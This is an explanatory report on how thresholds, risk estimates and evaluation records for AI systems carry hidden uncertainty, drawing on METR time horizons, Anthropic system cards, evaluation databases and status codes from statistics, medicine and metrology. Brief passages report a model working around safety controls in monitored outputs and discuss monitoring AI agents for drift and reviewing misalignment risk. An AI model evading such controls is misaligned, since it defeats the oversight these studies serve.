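The sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. A threshold chosen in testing for a classifier that screens chatbot requests can also be unsuitable in live use, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. About 95% of its flags are correct in a test set where half of the requests are harmful, but fewer than 2% are correct in live traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A team that chose the threshold because "95% of flags are correct" can't rely on that figure after launch, and the error rates may change too.

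A cut-off can also fail because it was set using different sample sizes from those the system compares in use. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system that banks could use to track their AI agents and suspend those that fail checks. One part compares an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline of approved reasoning and raises a flag when the distance between them is too large. To measure the distance that chance alone produces, a developer might split the 500 baseline samples in half and compare the two sets of 250. In use, however, the system compares all 500 with the agent's latest 100.

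In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the cut-off was first set by comparing two samples of 250, but in use it was applied to comparisons between samples of 500 and 100. The variance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in the first case and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in the second, which is 50% higher. As a result, the cut-off flagged about 90% of normal behaviour among the highest-risk agents instead of the intended 5%. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by setting the cut-off with samples of 500 and 100. They caution that the corrected cut-off could still raise too many false alarms if real agents' behaviour drifts slowly or varies more than the baseline.

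### METR's time horizons

Several of these errors affect the 50% time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

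METR's time-horizon estimates have wide intervals. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company's policy required extra safeguards at 10 hours, Opus 4.5 would be exempt and Opus 4.6 would not, although both intervals include 10 hours.

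The intervals are so wide because the newest models solve most of the tasks, and few of the tasks are long. In another analysis, from March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that people often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they report that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and they estimate that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

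The published intervals mainly reflect which tasks happened to be in the test, so they leave out other doubts:

- **The curve.** METR found that its usual curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, and that reasonable alternatives give recent models shorter 50% horizons. *How to game the METR plot* describes an older case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and this pulled the curve down.
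- **The human times.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in these times to METR's analysis, and the intervals grew by 14%. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- **The scale.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

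The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. But it could also be wrong if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. A company can therefore use the trend to plan when it will need harder tests, but it shouldn't use a single estimate to decide whether a model is above or below a 10-hour limit.

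How a time horizon is used also matters, because METR measures it on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most work is less tidy and workers know more about its context.

### Thresholds and weights set by judgement

Someone also has to choose the limit a score is compared with. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The model's developer then has stricter duties.

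By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the limit, though nobody supposes that the extra trillion tokens would make the model dangerous.

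The AI Act treats the figure as a presumption. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

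The Act therefore allows for the number to become outdated, but it sets no expiry date, so somebody has to notice when an amendment is due. Barnett and Thiergart note that better algorithms and improvements made after training can produce dangerous capabilities without more training compute. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but still recommend it as a first filter, because a company can measure it easily and forecast it early in development.

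Governance software has thresholds and weights of its own, often as default settings. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system gives each agent a risk score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential harm from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and T is a score for the tools it can use, capped at 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents scoring at least 75% of that (28.5) go into Tier 1, which has the strictest checks, and agents scoring below 40% go into Tier 3. An appendix headed "Recommended Calibration Parameters" lists many of the system's constants, but the paper gives little support for most of them.

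| Constant | Value | Support in the paper | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on harm and autonomy | 0.6 | None | Assumed |
| Cap on the tool score | 20 | Chosen for the simulation; real users should calibrate it | Assumed |
| Tier boundaries | 75% and 40% of the highest score | None | Assumed |
| Penalties when an upstream agent has failed or is blocked | 15 and 5 | None for the values | Assumed |
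| Multiple of the drift cut-off that triggers quarantine | 1.5 | Reasons for having a second, higher limit, but none for 1.5 | Assumed |
| Drift cut-off | Calculated for each agent | Resampling, tested on simulated data | Provisional |

These choices can change how a bank treats an agent. One of the paper's 17 example agents, which reports on a bank's capital, has I = 10, A = 4 and T = 12.5. It scores 29.0 and is in Tier 1. If the bank raised the cap on tool scores from 20 to 22, the agent's score would stay the same, but the highest possible score would rise to 38.8 and the Tier 1 boundary to 29.1. The agent would drop to Tier 2, which under the appendix means 200 baseline samples instead of 500 and a daily check for changes to its instructions instead of a check at every use.

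The appendix leaves out the cap and the paper's advice to calibrate it on operational data. An engineer who copied the appendix into a settings file would get the other constants under the heading "recommended", with no advice to calibrate them.

The simulation doesn't show that 1.5 is the right multiplier either. Every normal agent scored below 0.9 times the drift cut-off, and every agent with simulated drift scored at least 3.3 times the cut-off, so any multiplier between 1 and 3.3 would have separated the two groups equally well.

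Narayanan and Nagaraj handle the penalties better. Their system suspends an agent if anything upstream of it has failed, whatever the penalties are, and uses the penalties only to report severity. It is sensible to keep a constant out of the decision when nobody can justify it. Under an alternative rule that they reject, an agent would be suspended once its penalties reached 15, so three blocked upstream agents would count as much as one failure.

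### Estimates of catastrophic risk

A company could limit the risk itself instead of compute or test scores. American aviation rules do this by limiting failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates too unreliable for such a rule. They advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds (limits on what a model can do before it needs more safeguards), and rely mainly on those thresholds, with risk estimates informing decisions but not determining them.

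Companies have since published long risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on verbal estimates when it assesses misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. For example, it calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Such wording avoids false precision, but without a stated range, two readers can agree on "very unlikely" and mean probabilities that differ tenfold.

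Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review that METR published in October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the effectiveness of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

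A reader can consistently accept the conclusion and doubt the methods. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct in a room at 20 degrees, but its reading gives no information about the room. The reviewers' own reason for thinking the risk is low also weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

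In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use as a trigger if well-informed reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it, though a company can still add safeguards as a precaution.

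Companies need not wait for a validated threshold before setting a limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits set in advance help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and help ensure that somebody acts on the results. At the release gate, the 3% limit was borrowed and untested, but the policy lead chose it before the score came in. Without it, a manager with a launch date to meet could decide that almost any score was tolerable.

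This is a good argument for having a threshold, but only if the threshold doesn't change during the test. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and moving the threshold has the same effect. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These updates may well be improvements. To distinguish an improvement from a convenient change, outsiders need to know when and why the company changed the threshold, and whether it had already seen the results.

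## What model cards and evaluation records say about uncertainty

Outsiders can judge a changed threshold only if somebody has written down its history. AI developers put most of their caveats in model cards or system cards, which are written for human readers. Since February 2026 they have also had a shared machine-readable format for test results. Both the cards and the format can include error bars, but neither has a standard field for whether a number is assumed, provisional, validated or expired.

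### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers publish a one- to two-page document with every model they release. Its nine sections cover model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

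Several of these sections cover uncertainty. In the metrics section, developers state any decision thresholds and why they chose them. They also explain how they estimated the variation in their results, for example by averaging five runs. In the quantitative analyses section, they report results by group, such as age, sex and combinations of the two, with confidence intervals "when possible".

Intervals matter more when results are broken down by group, because each group is smaller than the whole. Suppose the evaluation team at the release gate had split its 400 prompts evenly between eight languages, and the judge had flagged one reply in each. Every language would have the same 2.0% rate as the total, but with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10.5%.

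Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They report 95% intervals and explain that they chose a threshold of 0.5 because all four error rates then fall between 4% and 14%. They also warn that the test data had no labels for skin type. The card template has no place to record when somebody last checked a threshold, or whether it is still a guess. The closest item is a question under caveats about whether the results suggest further testing.

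Model cards also depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well.

Model cards usually include scores but rarely caveats. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. More than half had sections on model details, training data and intended use, but almost none had a section on caveats and recommendations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. About 60% listed uses the model is unsuited to. None of the audit's 11 categories covers uncertainty, so we can't tell from it how many of the scores came with an interval.

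Information can also be present but hard to find. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), four people checked 500 cards against the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They needed a middle category, between complete and missing, for details that were in the wrong section or only in a linked paper. A person can follow the link, but a script that reads only the expected section will miss these details.

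### Anthropic's system cards

Frontier developers now publish system cards, which cover safety testing as well as performance. These cards are no longer short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September and has more than 200 pages.

In the card's executive summary, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The summary describes a small drop in factual accuracy compared with an earlier model as "within error bars". It reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure counts only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught, and the summary doesn't give the share of cases the monitoring catches, so the figure has the same weakness as the judge's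 2.0%.

In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result "inconclusive", which is close to a status label. Its reasons are that the test appears saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated targets instead of people. These are fair reasons to doubt the score, but if a score inside the range is inconclusive, the test can be used to clear a model but not to show that it has crossed the threshold. A script that compared the score with the range would give a different answer from Anthropic's.

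In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of another model, Claude Opus 5, as "very low". The September card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Because the rating reflects both the size of the risk and the strength of the evidence, readers need the accompanying explanation to know which changed.

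Corrections are also written in prose. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a list of changes two days later. One change corrects the setting at which Fable 5 did best on a benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". Publishing this list is good practice, but anyone who had already copied the old setting into a spreadsheet would have to reopen the PDF to learn that it had changed.

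A language model can extract all these caveats from a PDF, but a release gate needs fields with fixed meanings. A conventional script can't compare "some uncertainty" with "inconclusive", and two language models might rank them differently.

### Every Eval Ever

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, present a schema for test results, which is a list of named fields with rules about what each may contain. They also run a public database of results in this format, which held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models by May 2026. One reason for the project is that tests with the same name can differ. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the MMLU benchmark because the testers used different software.

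These are the fields in version 0.2.2 that bear on uncertainty, the evaluator's identity or status:

| Field | What it holds | Must contributors fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| `source_organization_name` | Who provides the data | Yes |
| `evaluator_relationship` | Whether the developer, an outsider, both together or somebody else ran the test | Yes |
| `source_type` | Whether the result comes from a test run or a document | Yes |
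| `retrieved_timestamp` | When somebody created the record | Yes |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When somebody ran the test | No |
| `eval_library` | The testing software and its version | Yes, but "unknown" is allowed |
| `score` | The result | Yes |
| `uncertainty` | Standard error, confidence interval, sample size | No |
| `llm_scoring` | The judge model and its instructions | No |
| `generation_config` | Settings such as the maximum length of a reply | No |
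| `additional_details` | Anything else, as text | No |

The only required date is when the record was created, not when the test was run. If somebody copies a 2024 result into the database in 2026, the record needs only the 2026 date, and a program that checks for expired results could mistake it for a new one.

The uncertainty field covers the spread of the score, which van der Bles and colleagues call direct uncertainty. There is no field for how often the judge model is right, the threshold the score will be compared with, or calibration status. The schema doesn't allow contributors to add top-level fields, so they can only put this information in the free-text details.

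Batzner and colleagues report that, among the optional fields, sample size is present in 30% of results on average and temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, in 23%. These averages probably overstate how complete the database is, because they give each of 31 source formats equal weight. By the same method, the field for the service that ran the model is filled in 27% of the time on average, but it is blank or "unknown" in about 98% of individual results.

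The project has a plan for marking whole records. Nobody can edit a record after it enters the database, so that earlier analyses stay reproducible, but maintainers can mark it as disputed, superseded or retracted. These labels describe whether the record is correct, not how well anyone has validated the number in it.

Converting old results can also create false information. The database has converters for several common testing programs, and one of them writes a score of 0.0 and "incorrect" for any answer with no numeric score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the software fails to score 10, and the model gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy on the scored questions is 80%, but averaging the converted file gives 72%. On a test of toxic language, where lower is better, the same zero would make an unscored reply look harmless.

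The maintainers know that parts of the schema need work. In July 2026, the *Review summary* from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, listed 79 open comments. Contributors disagreed about what `evaluator_relationship` means, and one pointed out that nothing distinguishes an average over many benchmarks from a single benchmark's score. The coalition also asks whether "unknown" suits every kind of field, and warns against treating one policy as settled.

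### Evaluation Cards and their audit

Records with gaps are still useful if somebody points out the gaps. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that does this automatically. It takes test results from Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model has compiled from papers and websites, and basic facts about each model from public catalogues. It splits the results into single entries, each with one model, one benchmark and one metric. It then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and computes four signals:

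- **Reproducibility** shows whether an entry includes the temperature and the maximum reply length. For AI agents, it also covers the testing software, the plan and the limits of the test.
- **Completeness** is the average share of 28 documentation fields that have content for a benchmark.
- **Provenance** shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
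- **Comparability** warns readers when scores for the same entry differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, between test set-ups or between organisations.

Researchers see the names of the missing fields, while other readers see sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is a good way to handle missing information because it tells readers about gaps they might otherwise overlook, so they can act on them.

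In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the reproducibility fields. When developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

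These figures describe what reached the database. A developer may have published the temperature in a paper from which somebody copied only the score. In that case, better copying would help, but if the developer never published the temperature, only better reporting would. A program that reads the database lacks the temperature either way. The signal also covers only how to repeat a test, so the team at the release gate could fill in both settings and clear the warning without checking any of the judge's decisions.

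Median completeness was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This low figure partly reflects how the system collects its data. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks reported for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. Many of the others may have good papers that nobody has converted into descriptions yet.

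One of the 28 fields, `lifecycle_status`, comes close to flagging expired numbers by recording whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded. The field is optional for developers, and the audit found it blank for every benchmark.

The third main finding is that when several organisations report scores for the same model and benchmark, the scores often differ. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among the 181 groups of scores that several organisations had reported for the same metric, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some gaps are far too large to be chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model QwQ-32B scores about 12% on one leaderboard and 76% on another.

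Some of the disagreements behind the 51.9% may be between scores on different tests, because the system matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a sample. Others may be between different models. One of the paper's examples is "Llama 3.2", with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

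The 5% threshold is also uniform and ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If a model can answer half of all questions of a given type, and two organisations each test it on 100 of them chosen at random, their scores will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time. For rare events the threshold is too lenient. Harm rates of 2% and 4% would count as agreeing, although one passes the release gate and the other fails it.

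### What a blank field means

Both projects deliberately accept incomplete records. Batzner and colleagues argue that a strict standard would exclude most existing results, and the audit supports them. If the database had required the reproducibility fields, only 1,763 of its 50,461 entries would have qualified. With most of the scores missing, nobody could have discovered the disagreements between organisations. Reuel and colleagues add that forms and checklists for evaluators have a poor record of adoption.

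Strict rules can also produce worse data. A contributor who must enter a number and doesn't have one may type a zero, which would be hard to detect later, whereas a blank wouldn't be mistaken for a measurement.

An empty uncertainty field can mean that the testers did not estimate the error, or that they estimated it and left it out, sometimes deliberately. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an earlier interview study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

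Software tends to handle missing uncertainty in the way that makes a result look best. If the standard error is missing, a programmer may have the script use zero, which makes the result with the least documentation look like the most exact one in the table. The comparability formula has a similar problem, because it gives a 0 both when organisations agree and when only one has reported a score. A reader can tell these cases apart by checking the provenance signal, but a program that reads only the comparability value can't.

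Good documentation can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades, partly to discourage "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test.

A better compromise would be to require contributors to fill in each field with either a value or one of three labels: "not measured", "measured but not published" or "not applicable". Statistical agencies already do something similar. This would take a few seconds per field and exclude nobody. People converting old results couldn't always tell which label applies, so they would need a further option, "not stated in the source".

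### A record for the release gate

Here is how the invented company could record its result in Every Eval Ever's format, shortened by leaving out identifiers and some other compulsory fields:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Company",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Harmful replies",
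    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "llm_scoring": {
        "judges": [{"model_info": {"name": "Judge", "id": "example/judge"}}],
        "input_prompt": "Is this reply harmful?"
      }
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.02,
      "uncertainty": {
        "confidence_interval": {
          "lower": 0.010, "upper": 0.039, "confidence_level": 0.95
        },
        "num_samples": 400
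      }
    }
  }]
}
```

This record is much better than "passed" because a colleague who opens it six months later can see that the company tested its own product, which judge it used, and that the interval extends above 3%. If the company replaces the judge, a program could detect the new name.

The record has no entry for the judge's error rates, the 3% limit or the status of any of them. The team could add these as text inside `score_details`:

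```json
"details": {
  "judge_catch_rate": "provisional: 16 harmful outputs",
  "judge_false_alarm_rate": "assumed zero: never tested",
  "release_limit": "0.03, provisional: from an older product"
}
```

The format allows this, and a person would understand it. But another company might write "judge_recall" and "preliminary", and a program would have no way to detect that the two records mean the same thing. The text can also get lost when the score is shown elsewhere. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on a model's page with a link to the full record, so readers have to follow the link to see the rest.

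The maintainers can add an optional field without a long procedure, but persuading them to add one for calibration status may be harder. When they designed the schema, they included only fields that an existing testing program or published result already reported. Under that rule, someone would have to start publishing status labels before the maintainers would add a field for them.

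## Metadata standards that mark a value as uncertain or provisional

Other fields already publish the kind of status labels that Every Eval Ever lacks. Statistical agencies put a letter beside a growth figure they expect to revise, and hospital software can distinguish a preliminary blood result from a final one. These labels are most useful when a rule also specifies how the receiving program should handle them.

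### Letters beside official statistics

Central banks and statistical agencies exchange data in a format called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), in which each value can have a status code. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) includes these codes for doubt about a value:

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | The source usually has enough confidence in the value and expects no dramatic revision |
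| P | Provisional | The source used its standard method but almost certainly expects to revise the value |
| E | Estimated | The value comes from an estimation method, limited data or ad hoc sampling |
| G | Experimental | The definitions or collection methods are still under development |
| U | Low reliability | The value exists, but its quality is low |
| V | Unvalidated | The value is as the respondent sent it, with no further check |
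| _U | Unknown | The status of the value is not available |

"Provisional" has a narrower meaning in SDMX than in everyday use. The judge model's catch rate at the release gate, which is based on 16 outputs, is closer to an E or a U than to a P, because the team had no standard method and no plan to revise the figure. A developer's benchmark score copied into a database unchecked would be a V. None of the codes fits the false-alarm rate of zero well, because that number was assumed and statistical agencies don't normally publish assumed numbers.

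Missing values also have separate codes. M means that the value cannot exist, L that the data exist but nobody collected them, and Q that the agency suppressed the value, for example to protect confidentiality.

If a data set doesn't make the status field compulsory, a program may treat a blank as an A, the best rating, even when the sender just forgot to fill it in. The November 2025 version added _U, and also X for values from an outside organisation that supplied no status, but these codes help only if somebody enters them.

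A single-letter code can also omit relevant information. According to SDMX's *OBS_STATUS*, several events may affect the same value, as when an agency changes its method and also has to estimate. If a file has room for only one code, the sender must choose which event to report.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses a similar list, with p for provisional, e for estimated and u for low reliability. Under older Eurostat guidance, an EU total that includes an estimated value for any country should also get an e. An estimate for Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population, is therefore enough to put an e on the total for all 27 countries. A reader can't tell from the flag whether the estimated part is negligible or most of the total.

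The meaning of a letter code depends on the list it comes from. Since January 2025, Eurostat has kept separate lists for status and confidentiality. A lowercase p in the status list means "provisional", while a capital P in the confidentiality list marks information under non-statistical secrecy arrangements. In *Data Aging Status*, a table of internal codes at the US Geological Survey, P means "published" and marks a record as final. A program that copied only the letter from one system to another could therefore mark a provisional value as final.

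### Rules for the receiving program

The US Geological Survey (USGS) measures river flow and puts many readings online in real time. Ice, log jams and algae can distort the readings, so new ones are provisional until staff review them. Staff typically finalise the previous 180 days of data about every 90 days, according to USGS's *Provisional Data Disclaimer*. Until then, USGS's *Provisional Data Statement* cautions users to consider the data's provisional nature before making decisions about safety or large sums of money.

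USGS's own software uses only approved data to calculate averages, percentiles and other statistics, and recalculates them when staff approve new data or revise old data, as the agency's *Statistics documentation* explains. Provisional readings still appear on graphs, but USGS's *Statistics Service Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they are left out of the statistics because some will be wrong or missing, and statistics based on them would be misleading.

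This arrangement suits rivers because someone watching a flood needs today's reading at once, while the long-term average for 4 May can wait six months. A release gate could work the same way. The people deciding about this chatbot would see the 2.0% harm rate, but the company would leave it out of its figures for a normal harm rate until somebody had tested the judge. The third product team in the invented example, which took 2.0% as normal for a safe chatbot, would then have had no such figure to copy.

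A statistic based on approved data can still be inexact. USGS's software doesn't check for incorrect or negative values or require a minimum number of observations, although it reports how many it used. It also rounds results to three decimal places regardless of significant figures, so an average of two approved readings can look as precise as an average of two thousand. USGS plans to address the rounding problem.

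Health records have a stricter rule for programs that receive data. Many hospitals and laboratories exchange records in FHIR, a format from the standards organisation HL7. A laboratory result in FHIR is an "observation", and it must have exactly one status, as the *FHIR Osiris Implementation Guide* shows. HL7 defines these among others:

- **Preliminary:** an initial or interim result, which may be incomplete or unverified.
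- **Final:** a complete result that needs no further action.
- **Amended:** a result that somebody changed after it was final. A narrower code, "corrected", means that the change fixed an error.
- **Entered in error:** a record that should never have existed, although people may have based real decisions on it.

If a clerk files a blood result under the wrong patient, the hospital can mark it "entered in error" instead of deleting it. Other systems that hold a copy can then detect the change and stop using the result.

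HL7's *Conformance Rules* treat the status as a "modifier" element, one that can reverse or cancel the meaning of the record around it. For example, a potassium level marked "entered in error" isn't that patient's potassium level. An earlier version required any program that used the data to account for a modifier's effect on them, though a program could comply by rejecting every record whose status it couldn't handle. An HL7 draft exempted programs that only move whole records unchanged, but not those that copy or filter data for display, decision support or conversion to another format.

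That exception is well placed, because a number is most likely to lose its label when somebody copies it out of its record. FHIR also allows ordinary extensions, which add detail without changing a record's meaning and can be safely ignored by a program that doesn't recognise them, according to HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*. The free-text notes in the release gate's record work like ordinary extensions, because a script can skip "assumed zero: never tested" and still read the score of 0.02. If the status were a modifier instead, the script would have to handle the word "provisional" or refuse the record.

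Rejecting provisional values also causes problems. A hospital system that rejected all preliminary results would hide urgent ones from doctors, and engineers may relabel the inputs if a check keeps rejecting their records. Programs therefore need a way to accept a provisional value for some uses, such as a display, and refuse it for others.

### Calibration labels and traceability

A blood result can be final and still come from a badly calibrated analyser. Laboratories deal with this partly by labelling their equipment. The international standard they follow, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), known as ISO/IEC 17025, requires any equipment that needs calibration to have a label or code that lets its user readily see its calibration status or period of validity. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018)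 reproduces the standard's requirements.

The laboratory keeps a more detailed record than the label shows, including the results of each calibration, the criteria for accepting them, the software version, and the date of the next calibration or the interval between calibrations. If a device gives questionable results, the laboratory must take it out of service and examine the effect of the fault, which can mean reviewing earlier results.

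A judge model could have the same kind of record, listing the model's version, the 16 labelled outputs, the catch rate the team had required in advance, and a date for the next test. When the supplier updated the model, the version would no longer match and the label would lapse. If the team later found that the judge missed half the harm, it could use the record to help find the other products that had passed with the same judge.

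The reference used in a calibration also needs to be calibrated. A shop checks its scale with a weight, a calibration laboratory has checked that weight against a better one, and the comparisons lead back to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call this traceability. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the field's standard vocabulary, defines it as the property of a result that can be linked to a reference by a complete, recorded series of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty.

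According to the JCGM's notes, a traceable result can still contain mistakes, and its uncertainty can be too large for the purpose. The JCGM also advises laboratories to put effort into each input in proportion to its contribution to the result. At the release gate, that means testing for false alarms first. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the estimated harm rate falls from 2.0% to about 1.0%. If it catches 80% of harmful replies instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from about 2.2% to 2.5%. The team had used its 16 labelled outputs to test for missed harmful replies, the less important error.

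Calibrated instruments used to come with a certificate on paper or as a PDF. National metrology institutes, led by Germany's PTB, have developed a digital calibration certificate, an XML file with fixed fields for the value, its unit and its uncertainty. The laboratory can sign the file electronically so that a program can detect later changes. A customer's software can apply the correction without anyone retyping it.

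Calibration certificates usually omit a recommended calibration interval, because ISO/IEC 17025 forbids a laboratory to include one unless the customer has agreed. An instrument in a dusty workshop may drift faster than the same model in a clean room, so the owner is better placed to set the date. Similarly, a firm that sells tested judge models could certify how a judge did on a given set of replies in October, but it wouldn't know that a customer was about to use the judge in Turkish.

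### Separate grades for the evidence

These labels give a reader little idea of how good the evidence is. NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), conveys this with five entries for each figure: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability. The pedigree is a set of grades, often from 0 to 4, on questions such as how directly the quantity was measured, how much data there was, and how well the method was validated.

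For the release gate, the numeral is 2.0, the unit is per cent of replies, and the spread is 1.0 to 3.9. The pedigree might include a 3 for the amount of data and a 1 for validation. If the company ran 40,000 prompts, the spread would shrink and the grade for the amount of data might rise to 4, but the validation grade would stay at 1.

The grades are judgements, and two people may grade the same figure differently. Users of NUSAP often average the grades, though nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 3 to 4. The Carnegie Mellon group found the same fault in CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. Averaging also hides the worst grade. A figure graded 4, 4, 4 and 0 averages 3, even if the 0 is for validation.

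The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, instead uses words on two separate scales. Its 2010 guidance gives each likelihood term a range of probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The second scale runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence, which is not a probability but depends on the quality of the evidence and how far its sources agree.

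The IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and separately states high confidence in that range, so a critic can dispute either one. With separate scales like these, Anthropic could have kept its rating for misalignment risk at "very low" and lowered its confidence, instead of moving the rating to "low", if that was what it meant.

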